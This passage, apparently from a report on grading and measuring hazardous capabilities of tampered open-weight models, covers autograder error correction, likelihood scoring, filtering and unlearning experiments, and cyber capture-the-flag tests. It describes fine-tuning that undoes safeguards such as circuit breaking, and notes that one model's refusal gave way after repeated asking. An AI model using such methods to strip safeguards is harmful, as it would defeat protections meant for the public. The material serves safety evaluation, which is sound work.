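The second study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), reused 48 questions from the first. Three biologists with doctorates had graded answers to these questions from Mistral-7B, a small model. Dev and colleagues treated the average of the three grades as the truth and tested several ways of getting a model to reproduce it.

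The simplest grading method was a single prompt containing the question, the answer and the experts' rubric. Another had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first. A third graded one rubric item at a time and added up the points. A fourth used DSPy, a program that adjusts the wording of the instructions until the judge does well on practice examples, here invented by other models. A fifth split broad criteria into weighted parts, but RAND used it only on student essays and on answers to harmful requests, not on the biology questions.

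The rubrics had between 1 and 22 items, so an error of two points could be trivial or enormous. Dev and colleagues therefore report a normalised error, which expresses each miss as a fraction of the scale. If $g_i$ is the judge's score for answer $i$, $e_i$ the experts' average and $s_i$ the length of the scale, then

$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|g_i - e_i|}{s_i}.$$

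If a judge gives an answer 15 out of 20 and the experts averaged 12, the judge's error on that answer is 0.15. The table shows the results for biology, and a lower error is better.

| Judge | Single prompt | One item at a time | Rewritten rubric | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.213 |
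| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.258 | 0.251 |

Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded the same answers and had an average error of 0.187. GPT-4.1 with the single prompt had a lower error, but once Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 0.015 and was not statistically significant. The model took 16 seconds and cost $0.16, while each assistant took about four hours and cost $240.

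With only 48 answers, most differences between methods are within the margin of error. Still, all three smaller models did best when they graded one item at a time, and the improvement for Claude 3.5 Haiku was large. This could be useful to evaluators who have to run a small judge on their own machine. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble applying many criteria at once.

A checklist greatly improved the judges in *SciHazard* by supplying an account of what a correct answer contained, which they had lacked. RAND's experts had already written that content into their rubrics, which may explain why extra structure did so little for the larger models.

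### Why matching non-experts is a weak standard

The research assistants marked each rubric item as present or absent. Someone who knows little biology can do much of that by comparing two texts, and the studies of answer matching had already found that models do this well. Neither the assistants nor a judge of equal skill could be expected to notice a fatal mistake that the rubric doesn't mention.

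A useless grader can also have a low normalised error. If the experts' scores all fell between 40% and 60% of the scale, a grader that gave every answer 50% without reading it would have an error of at most 0.10, which is lower than any error in the table.

The study also does not establish that GPT-4.1 and the assistants were equally good. Dev and colleagues calculated that it could reliably detect only differences of 0.08 or more, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 0.05 in either direction. All the answers came from one weak model, whose mistakes are probably easier to see than those of a strong model after tampering.

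A better standard for the judge would be another expert. With three experts, evaluators can measure how far one expert's grades are from the average of the other two, then compare the judge's grades with the same average. If the judge is no further away, it can replace an expert with little loss. Persaud and colleagues' claim of parity with experts is therefore the more important of RAND's two findings, though it rests on preliminary checks.

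### Dividing the work

At $60 an hour, grading the 360,000 answers in the first section's example would cost $1.8 million at the assistants' pace of five minutes an answer, and about $32 million at the pace of the *SciHazard* experts, who took almost an hour and a half per answer. GPT-4.1 would grade them for about $1,200. The obvious compromise is to have the judge grade everything and experts grade a random sample, plus the answers where the judge's grade is uncertain or a mistake would matter most.

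In *ChemArgus*, a model judge gives a verdict on each rubric point, with evidence and a confidence level, and people review the verdicts that are borderline or have low confidence. The paper describes agreement between the judge and people as high but gives no figure.

A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge can be confidently wrong, so confidence alone is a poor guide to whether a grade is correct. Only the random sample can reveal these confident mistakes.

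Evaluators also have to keep the two groups apart when they estimate how often the judge errs. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers and is unsure about 100. It is wrong on 30 of those and on 45 of the other 900, so its true error rate is 7.5%. Experts review all 100 uncertain answers and a random 40 of the rest, where they find two mistakes. Pooling everything gives 32 mistakes in 140 answers, or 23%, which is three times too high. The correct method weights each group by its share of all the answers:

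$$0.1 \times \frac{30}{100} + 0.9 \times \frac{2}{40} = 7.5\%.$$

Reviewing the uncertain answers fixes 30 of the judge's 75 mistakes. Most of the other 45 stay in the results, but the evaluators now know roughly how many there are.

Which grading mistakes matter most depends on what the evaluators will conclude. If they plan to report that a tampered model can give a complete, workable procedure, an expert should read every answer that supports that claim. This triage also limits how many people see the hazardous material.

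The UK Institute checks its judge whenever it tests a model that is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family. Experts typically grade 50 of the new model's answers for each question set. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen then assess the judge's reliability, measured by alpha, and its bias, meaning whether it grades answers from a particular source more harshly or leniently. They measure bias by comparing the shares of answers that the judge and the experts mark correct, separately for answers written by people and by each model. They had found no sign by this measure that judges favour their own answers. *Skewed Score* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates several such biases at once, including a preference for longer answers, and demonstrates it on simulated data.

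If the judge does badly, the Institute revises it, and rewriting the judge's instructions has helped most. Grading each answer several times and keeping the most common grade helps less. Five repeats are often enough for an improvement, and the gains diminish steeply after ten. The Institute adjusts the judge on one set of expert grades and tests it on another, because a judge tuned to particular answers will look better on those answers than on new ones.

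### Correcting the score

Researchers can also use expert grades to correct a judge's results. To do this, they need the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it fails. The local judge in the last section's example had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. If a model gives 200 correct answers and 500 wrong ones, such a judge passes 180 of the correct and 100 of the wrong. The measured accuracy is then 280 out of 700, or 40%, when the true accuracy is about 29%.

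Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse this calculation with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that the judge passes, $q_1$ its sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity, the corrected accuracy is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.4 + 0.8 - 1}{0.8 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 29\%.$$

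This judge gives a raw score of 20% to a model that gets everything wrong and 90% to a perfect one, so the score is too high for models whose true accuracy is below two thirds and too low for those above it. Differences between models shrink to 70% of their true size in the raw scores. If tampering raised true accuracy by 20 percentage points, the raw score would rise by only $0.7 \times 20 = 14$ points, and evaluators who skipped the correction would understate the recovered capability.

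*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this formula to harmless material. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs, and noted that this assumes the rates are the same throughout.

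The correction makes the score less precise because it divides any uncertainty in the error rates by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, a quantity called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers equally often, so a poor judge makes the corrected score very imprecise. Sometimes evaluators would get a more precise result by averaging the expert grades and ignoring the judge. In the best case for the correction, when half of the answers are correct, a judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 85% each to improve on the expert grades alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough.

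### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from the experts' average and uses the judge to refine it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) called it *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The judge grades all $N$ answers, and experts grade a random $n$ of them. If $f_i$ is the judge's grade and $y_i$ the expert's, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(f_j - y_j\right).$$

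The first term is the judge's score, and the second is the average amount by which the judge overrates answers in the experts' sample. Suppose the judge passes 40% of 10,000 answers. Experts grade 200 of them and pass 58, while the judge passes 82 of the same 200. The judge overrates by 24 answers in 200, or 12 percentage points, so the estimate is 28%. The experts' sample alone would give 29%. The estimate is a point lower because the judge passed 41% of the sample but 40% of all the answers, which suggests that the sample by chance contained slightly too many good ones.

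A poor judge doesn't bias this estimate, because the second term removes the judge's average error, however large. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions just don't make the result more precise. But no one may adjust the judge using the expert grades that go into the estimate, for the same reason that the Institute keeps two sets. The method also works with partial credit, since $f_i$ and $y_i$ can be any numbers.

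A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its grades are less informative. The margins of error below are for the four ways of using 200 expert grades, with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and a model with a true accuracy of 29%. They assume that the answers are independent, that the experts graded a random sample of them, and that the judge has graded a very large number.

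| Use of 200 expert grades | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average them and ignore the judge | ±6.3 |
| Estimate the judge's error rates and correct its score | ±7.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.5 |
| PPI++ | ±4.8 |

The judge gives a modest but useful gain in precision. With PPI++, 200 expert grades combined with the judge's grades are as precise as about 340 expert grades alone. Evaluators also still need the judge for tasks that require more than an average, such as finding the most dangerous answers.

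### Why a check made before tampering may fail afterwards

Reusing expert grades of the original model to correct the judge's score for the tampered one gives the wrong accuracy under prediction-powered inference, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the example of 700 answers, the judge overrated the original model by about 11 points. If tampering raises the true accuracy to 60%, or 420 correct answers, the judge passes 378 of those and 56 of the 280 wrong ones, for a score of 62%. Subtracting the old 11 points gives 51%, which is 9 points too low, because the judge has fewer wrong answers to pass by mistake and so overrates the tampered model less. Lee and colleagues recommend the correction based on error rates because it avoids this problem, and here it gives exactly 60%.

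But tampering may also change the judge's error rates. Before tampering, many wrong answers are refusals or vague remarks, which any judge can mark wrong. Afterwards, they may be long, confident procedures with one mistake in the middle. Suppose tampering makes the model more fluent but no more knowledgeable, so it still gets 200 of 700 answers right, while the judge's specificity drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The judge passes 180 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, or 54% of the total. Correcting this figure with the old error rates gives 49%. The evaluators would report that tampering had recovered 20 percentage points of capability, although the model's true score was still 29%.

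*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found differences of this kind between two ordinary models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, when Mistral Large graded their biology answers. The judge's Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind. PPI++, which used separate expert-labelled answers for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead to about 15 points.

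Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them, but finding no clear difference doesn't guarantee that the shared correction will be accurate. In mathematics, J didn't differ clearly between the two models, and their true accuracies were within half a point of each other, yet the shared correction still produced a gap of 9 points. Fiedler did not test tampered models, but tampering could easily change a model's style by as much as Gemma and Qwen differ.

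It is safest to treat a tampered model as a new one and collect new expert grades. The Institute's rule doesn't clearly require this, since a tampered model comes from a familiar family and may not be much more capable. Collecting 50 expert grades for each of the 360 altered versions in the first section's example would take 18,000 grades, which is too many. Evaluators could instead check one version from each of the nine attacks, which would take 450 grades, and then check the version with the highest score from the judge. That version may have scored highest partly because the judge overrated its answers, so the experts should grade a new set of them.

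## Measuring knowledge without asking for an answer

Expert graders and model judges both need an answer to grade, so every new version of a tampered model creates more grading. Evaluators of open-weight models hold the weights, so they can instead feed the model a correct text and measure how well it predicts each word from the words before it. The model writes nothing hazardous and nobody has to grade anything, but the resulting score is hard to interpret.

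### How a model scores a text

At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software generates text by picking one of the likely tokens and repeating the process. An evaluator can instead score an existing text by looking up the probability the model gives each token in it.

If each word in the sentence "Yoghurt contains milk and live bacteria" is one token, the model might give "milk" a probability of 0.5 after "Yoghurt contains". Given the correct preceding words each time, it might then give "and" 0.25, "live" 0.1 and "bacteria" 0.8. The probability of the whole ending is the product of these four numbers, 0.01.

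This product shrinks as a text gets longer, so researchers average the logarithms instead. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the average log-likelihood per token is

$$\bar\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{-\bar\ell}.$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is ln(0.01)/4, or −1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if choosing among about three equally likely tokens. Researchers often report the loss, $-\bar\ell$, in units called nats. If tampering raised the probability of "live" from 0.1 to 0.4, the loss would fall from 1.15 to 0.80 and the perplexity to 2.2.

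An evaluator can run the original and tampered models on private hazardous documents and publish only the two average losses. The documents need the same protection as an answer key.

Publishing a model's loss on one short answer to many decimal places could still reveal that answer. Anyone could run the public weights on guesses until one produced the same loss. Hashed answers can be attacked in a similar way, but a slow hash makes each guess take longer. An average loss over hundreds of texts, rounded to two decimal places, is almost useless for checking a guess.

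### Documents, answers and cloze questions

Evaluators can apply this method to whole documents, reference answers or sets of possible answers. Whole documents are the easiest to collect, but most of their tokens carry no hazardous knowledge.

Scoring the probability a model gives a reference answer, given its question, concentrates on the facts. But the model may give a higher probability to another wording of the same answer. If it gives "carbon dioxide" a probability of 0.6 and "CO₂" 0.3, a reference answer of "CO₂" scores only 0.3, although the two correct wordings total 0.9. An answer matcher avoids this problem because it can accept either wording.

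Unwillingness can also lower the score, because a model trained to refuse gives some of its probability to phrases like "I'm sorry". *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to WMDP's biology questions and counted the most probable option as the model's choice. The original model chose the fifth option 12% of the time. Versions trained with two different unlearning methods chose it 63% and 94% of the time.

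In cloze scoring, the evaluator scores several possible answers separately, and the likeliest counts as the model's choice. If $|a_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $a_i$, the choice for question $Q$ is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a_i} \; \frac{1}{|a_i|} \ln p_\theta(a_i \mid Q).$$

Dividing by length stops short answers from scoring higher just because they are short. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.1 is ten times as likely as the four-token ending about yoghurt, but its average log-likelihood per token is −2.30, lower than the longer answer's −1.15. Dividing by length can also favour long answers too much, because their later words are often easy to predict.

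The options never appear together, so the model can't find the right one by elimination. A tendency to refuse should also matter less, because it lowers the probability of every option.

The choice of scoring method can reverse a conclusion about tampering. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes models that had unlearned the biology covered by WMDP and then received further training. Their accuracy tended to return to its original level when the researchers took the most likely letter as the model's answer, but often didn't when they took the most likely answer text.

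### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used cloze scoring in *Deep Ignorance* to test whether a model that has never read about a dangerous subject stays ignorant after tampering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let some back in.

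O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP's biology questions but didn't trust the standard multiple-choice format. Always picking the longest option scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. They removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left a shortcut-resistant set of 868. For a separate cloze set, which doesn't show the options, they started from the full 1,273 questions and dropped 197 that make no sense without them, such as those with "both A and C" as an option. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

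| Model | All questions | Guessable from the options | Shortcut-resistant | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

The filtered models score well enough on the full test to suggest a fair amount of knowledge, but no better than chance on the cloze set. Some of their remaining score on the shortcut-resistant set may come from subtler shortcuts, since a question stayed in that set if even one of the three models failed to guess the answer.

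To rule out unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about two points on the shortcut-resistant set, so the gap between them remained.

However, a chance score on cloze questions is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it seems. The unfiltered model was trained on the relevant documents and still scored only 11 points above chance. Llama 3.1 got 72% of the full test right but only 46% of the cloze questions. The cloze format evidently misses much of a model's knowledge, so a filtered model could have kept some of it without scoring above the 25% expected by chance.

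#### Ten thousand steps of further training

O'Brien and colleagues then tampered with the models by training them on about 24,000 biology papers that the WMDP team had collected. Training ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, far longer than in the earlier studies they surveyed. The filtered models resisted this better than unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to quickly undo circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

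One attack, which altered the models' internal activity directly, did raise scores on the shortcut-resistant multiple-choice questions, but not on the cloze questions. The researchers suspect that it taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who saw only the multiple-choice scores might have reported that the models had recovered the knowledge.

The resistance is impressive compared with earlier safeguards, but the computing is still cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of these training runs would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining good training data to be the main obstacle.

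The papers may also have been poor training material for this test. *SHRED* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the collection. If so, some of the filtered models' failure to recover is due to the attackers' choice of training material. Training on questions and answers might have worked better.

Cloze scores also don't measure how well a model can use a document it is given. When the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models answered well. No defence they tried withstood further training combined with such a passage.

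### Models that write sequences

Some open-weight biology models produce genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, so evaluators can't ask them questions. Likelihood is a natural measure for these models.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested Evo 2, a model of DNA. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. The team trained it further on viruses from a single genus but held out one species. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics chip, the model's perplexity on the held-out species fell to the level of harmless sequences like those in the original data.

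Holding out a whole genus made recovery much harder. In one virus family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity on the held-out genus by about 20%, but it stayed above the harmless level. In another family, 2,000 steps did not lower it significantly.

The design resembles Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts, but a model could hardly infer their facts from one another. Related viruses share much of their sequence, so Evo 2 could have learned about the held-out species from its relatives. The Evo 2 test shows that leaving out one species offers little protection, but it doesn't show whether Evo 2 already contained information about that species.

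Wei and colleagues also measured how well Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations on a virus's proteins, which is closer to a usable skill. After 2,000 training steps on a broader set of viruses, the correlation between its predictions and laboratory results rose from 0.03 to 0.16. This approached the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses, but the training took about 29 hours of computing.

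Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite order. They trained protein models of up to three billion parameters with and without viral proteins, then tried to restore what the filtered models had missed. These models predict hidden parts of a protein from the parts on both sides, and the loss measures their error. In the largest model, restoring the loss on viral proteins took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations), costing at most $80. Restoring its predictions of mutation effects took only 5 to 7 exaFLOPs.

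In their models with 150 million parameters or fewer, filtering raised the loss on viral proteins but had no statistically significant effect on mutation predictions. An evaluator therefore can't assume that loss will give early warning of a usable skill, or that a change in loss means the skill has changed.

### What a falling loss can mean

A tampered model's loss on hazardous text can fall because the model has learned the field's style. Suppose a 100-token passage about yoghurt contains five tokens that carry the important facts. Training on unrelated dairy papers might teach the model none of those facts but lower the loss on each of the other 95 tokens by 0.1 nats, which would reduce the average loss by 0.095 nats. Learning only the facts might lower the loss on each of the five tokens by 1 nat, which would reduce the average by only 0.05 nats.

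Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, show that a model can produce medical vocabulary with little medical knowledge. They removed medical text from the training data of small language models and asked the largest ones common health questions. The models could produce medical words when a question contained some, but almost always misused them, as when one called bone cysts a type of bacteria. A model judge found correct answers about a tenth as often in the models with the finest-grained filtering as in the unfiltered model.

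Loss can also be low for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) looked for memorized DNA in model-generated sequences. The researchers took the lowest-perplexity sequence from each of 27 runs. None was a successful match, and 26 were too repetitive or simple to pass their quality checks.

Some kinds of text are harder for a model to predict, even if it has seen them in training. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026), a protein model had much higher perplexity on viral proteins than on proteins from cells. Unfamiliarity does not appear to be the main reason, because cellular proteins published after the model's release did not look more like viral ones. High perplexity on hazardous text is therefore poor evidence that a developer removed it from the training data.

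#### Recognizing and producing

A model may also give a good score to a correct text that it would rarely write. The ending "milk and live bacteria" has a perplexity of only 3.2, but the model would write those exact words once in a hundred attempts. In cloze scoring, a correct answer can rank first with a tiny probability if the other options have even lower ones.

The problem grows with length because the model is always given the correct text up to the point it is predicting. Suppose that a model writing its own yoghurt recipe would add the live yoghurt to milk at 85 °C, which would kill the bacteria. When an evaluator scores the model on the correct recipe instead, this mistake raises the loss on only a few tokens. The recipe then continues correctly, and the model gets full credit for predicting the remaining steps. The average loss therefore hides fatal errors, much as partial credit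 does.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested models on both documents and answers. They filtered medical text from the training data and, at regular intervals, trained the model to predict medical documents badly, a step they call suppression. They then tampered with the model by training it on medical articles. Their largest model needed 2.1 million tokens of such articles to match an unfiltered model's loss on similar articles, about 20 times as many as a model with filtering alone needed.

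Even after they continued the attack for about eight times as long, the suppressed model had a higher loss on the correct answers to medical questions than the model with filtering alone. An evaluator who stopped when the document loss matched would have recorded a full recovery and missed this lasting effect.

### Subtracting the change on harmless text

Tampering can also damage a model so that it predicts all text worse. The loss on hazardous documents may then rise even though the attack has uncovered hazardous knowledge. To correct for this, an evaluator can measure the change on harmless text of the same kind and subtract it. If $L_H$ is the loss on hazardous text, $L_B$ the loss on matched harmless text, and $\theta'$ the weights after tampering, then

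$$\text{specific gain} = \left[L_H(\theta) - L_H(\theta')\right] - \left[L_B(\theta) - L_B(\theta')\right].$$

The table gives two invented cases.

| Effect of the attack | Loss on hazardous text | Loss on harmless text | Fall on hazardous text | Specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly teaches style | 2.40 → 2.10 | 2.20 → 1.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Uncovers knowledge but damages fluency | 2.40 → 2.50 | 2.20 → 2.50 | −0.10 | 0.20 |

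Without the subtraction, the first attack looks much more dangerous than the second. With it, the order reverses.

The results of Maiwald and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation. In models with 650 million parameters, further training closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on viral proteins, while the loss on other proteins rose by 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Subtracting the change on other proteins barely alters the change on viral proteins, so a general improvement can't explain the recovery.

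The correction is only as good as the match between the two sets of text. For a hazardous laboratory protocol, a good match would be a harmless protocol of similar length, age and technical difficulty. Existing collections may not match closely enough. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) suggests that WMDP's hazardous and harmless collections differ in many ways besides hazard, and introduces new ones designed to remove most of those differences. If the match is too close, the harmless text may require some of the same knowledge, and subtracting its improvement would then hide a real gain.

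A tighter control changes one fact and leaves the rest of the text alone. For example, an evaluator could compare the probabilities the model assigns to "8 g" and "80 g" of sodium chloride in the recipe for phosphate-buffered saline. Style and general damage to the model should affect both about equally. But someone has to write plausible false versions of every important fact, which takes the same expertise as writing an answer key.

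In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used other checks when they removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. They compared models at points in training where the loss on harmless text was equal. They also looked at the loss on individual tokens, because a few extremely improbable tokens can raise the average while the model still predicts the rest well. They found that the increase in loss was spread broadly across the biology text.

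They also corrected for safeguards that only make certain words improbable everywhere. Such a safeguard can produce a very high loss that means little. In one of Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, two versions of suppression raised the loss on medical text by 0.5 and 11 nats. Nearly all of the larger increase disappeared within a few steps of further training, and the two models ended up about equally hard to restore. Rathi and Radford saw a similar rapid drop in loss in a model that had unlearned medicine. A high loss, like a low WMDP score, is therefore a sign of ignorance only if it persists after some retraining.

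Even a well-controlled specific gain of 0.05 nats has no fixed meaning. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet links such changes to biological risk for protein models. For language models, evaluators could tamper with a model in several ways and measure both the specific gain and the increase in correct free-form answers on a locked harmless subject, such as the school mathematics in the jailbreak tax study. If the two rose together, evaluators could use the specific gain to decide which altered versions an expert should review, though the relationship might not hold for a hazardous subject.

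## Letting a computer check cyber answers

Cyber tasks allow a much more direct measure than a likelihood score because a computer can run the model's answer and test whether it works. The evaluators set up a target on an isolated system, let the model attack it, and check for an agreed sign of success. Grading requires neither a reference answer nor an analysis of how the attack worked.

The sign of success is often a secret string, called a flag, that the model can reach only by breaking in. These tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which people race to solve security puzzles. In other tasks, the model has to supply an input that crashes a program. The grader can run the same input on a repaired copy, which shouldn't crash if the model found the intended flaw. In a third kind, the model has to change something it has no permission to change, such as a database entry, and a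 script then checks the entry.

### A toy task from start to score

Imagine a small program that stores ten numbered notes. A user types a number from 1 to 10 and the program prints that note. There is also a note 0, which only the administrator should see. The programmer made the program reject numbers above 10 but forgot to make it reject numbers below 1. An evaluator could turn this mistake into a graded task:

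1. A script generates a random flag of 32 hexadecimal digits and writes it into note 0.
2. The script starts the program in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection.
3. The model receives the program's source code, a command line and the instruction to find the flag.
4. The model reads the code, notices the missing check, asks for note 0 and submits the string it gets back.
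5. The script compares that string with the flag, records 1 for a match or 0 otherwise, and deletes the container.

The flag contains no information about the flaw, so nobody could learn how to break in from a leaked flag. Evaluators could also publish a hash of it. Hashed answers were easy to guess when they were temperatures or common chemicals, but this flag has $16^{32}$ possible values, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

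The check also accepts solutions that the evaluator never thought of. If the program had a second flaw, a model that used it to reach note 0 would get full credit, whereas an answer matcher would reject any method missing from the key. However, someone has to confirm that the task can be solved, usually by solving it, so the evaluators may still have a written solution.

### OpenAI's cyber tests of gpt-oss

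An automatic check can also provide the reward in training. Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges this way when they tried to make gpt-oss as good at hacking as possible. They trained it on 264 challenges, some at high-school or college level and some without a rating. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used Cybench, a public set of challenges, to decide when to stop training.

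The model could browse the web during training, and many of these challenges have solutions online. Wallace and colleagues had o3 search for sites that held solutions or the challenges' source code, repeated the search a few times, and blocked every site it found. They also blocked any page containing a flag or the name of a challenge, except where the name was a common security term. They saw no cases of the model using its browser to cheat.

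After the training, the score on professional challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. Wallace and colleagues also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out several steps in sequence. OpenAI rated four of them easy and one medium, and expected a security professional to solve them all. Every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

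gpt-oss had no refusals to lose on these tasks, and web access didn't help much either. The trained model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or gave up too early on a promising approach.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far persistence could make up for lack of skill. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$. But a model that fails once often fails again in the same way, so they fitted the formula

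$$\text{share solved} = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}.$$

An $\alpha$ below 1 means that repeated attempts add less than independent ones would. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to 10 independent ones. By this formula, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. This figure is rough because it extends a fitted curve well beyond the data.

Repeated attempts are a greater concern in cybersecurity than in biology because the attacker can run the same check as the grader. A person with 367 recipes for phosphate-buffered saline would have to mix them to find out which work, while a computer can try 367 programs without supervision. Wallace and colleagues note that trying many programs is practical against a copy of the software on the attacker's own machine, but would probably attract attention on someone else's live system.

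### Open-weight models in late 2026

Those results are now out of date. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. They used The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks a month earlier, reached step 11 on average. The best closed American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished six and seven attempts out of ten.

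The institutes also used ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is told about a flaw and has to write an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of it. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported a score of 100% for the closed model it describes, tested without its production safeguards.

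AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten in 2025. Part of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded person with little security experience to those suited to an expert with more than ten years of it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open-weight model for cyber tasks on 16 October 2026, six to seven months behind closed models. The two organizations use different tests, so Epoch AI's larger figure doesn't mean the gap has widened.

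According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 has also built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

Tampering may recover less in cyber than in biology. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the institutes' attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but attempted it after being asked a few more times. An attacker could still train a model to be more skilful, and AISI thinks its scores slightly understate what these models can do because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Repeated attempts have also become affordable. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they matched.

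### What a success proves

A captured flag proves that the model could break into this target under these conditions. A model that reads note 0 in the toy program can spot a missing check in a few lines of code, but it might overlook the same mistake in a million lines. The Last Ones is far more realistic, but it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a route to the goal. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out that a real attacker also has to find one, and that the public benchmarks mostly measure how well models build exploits.

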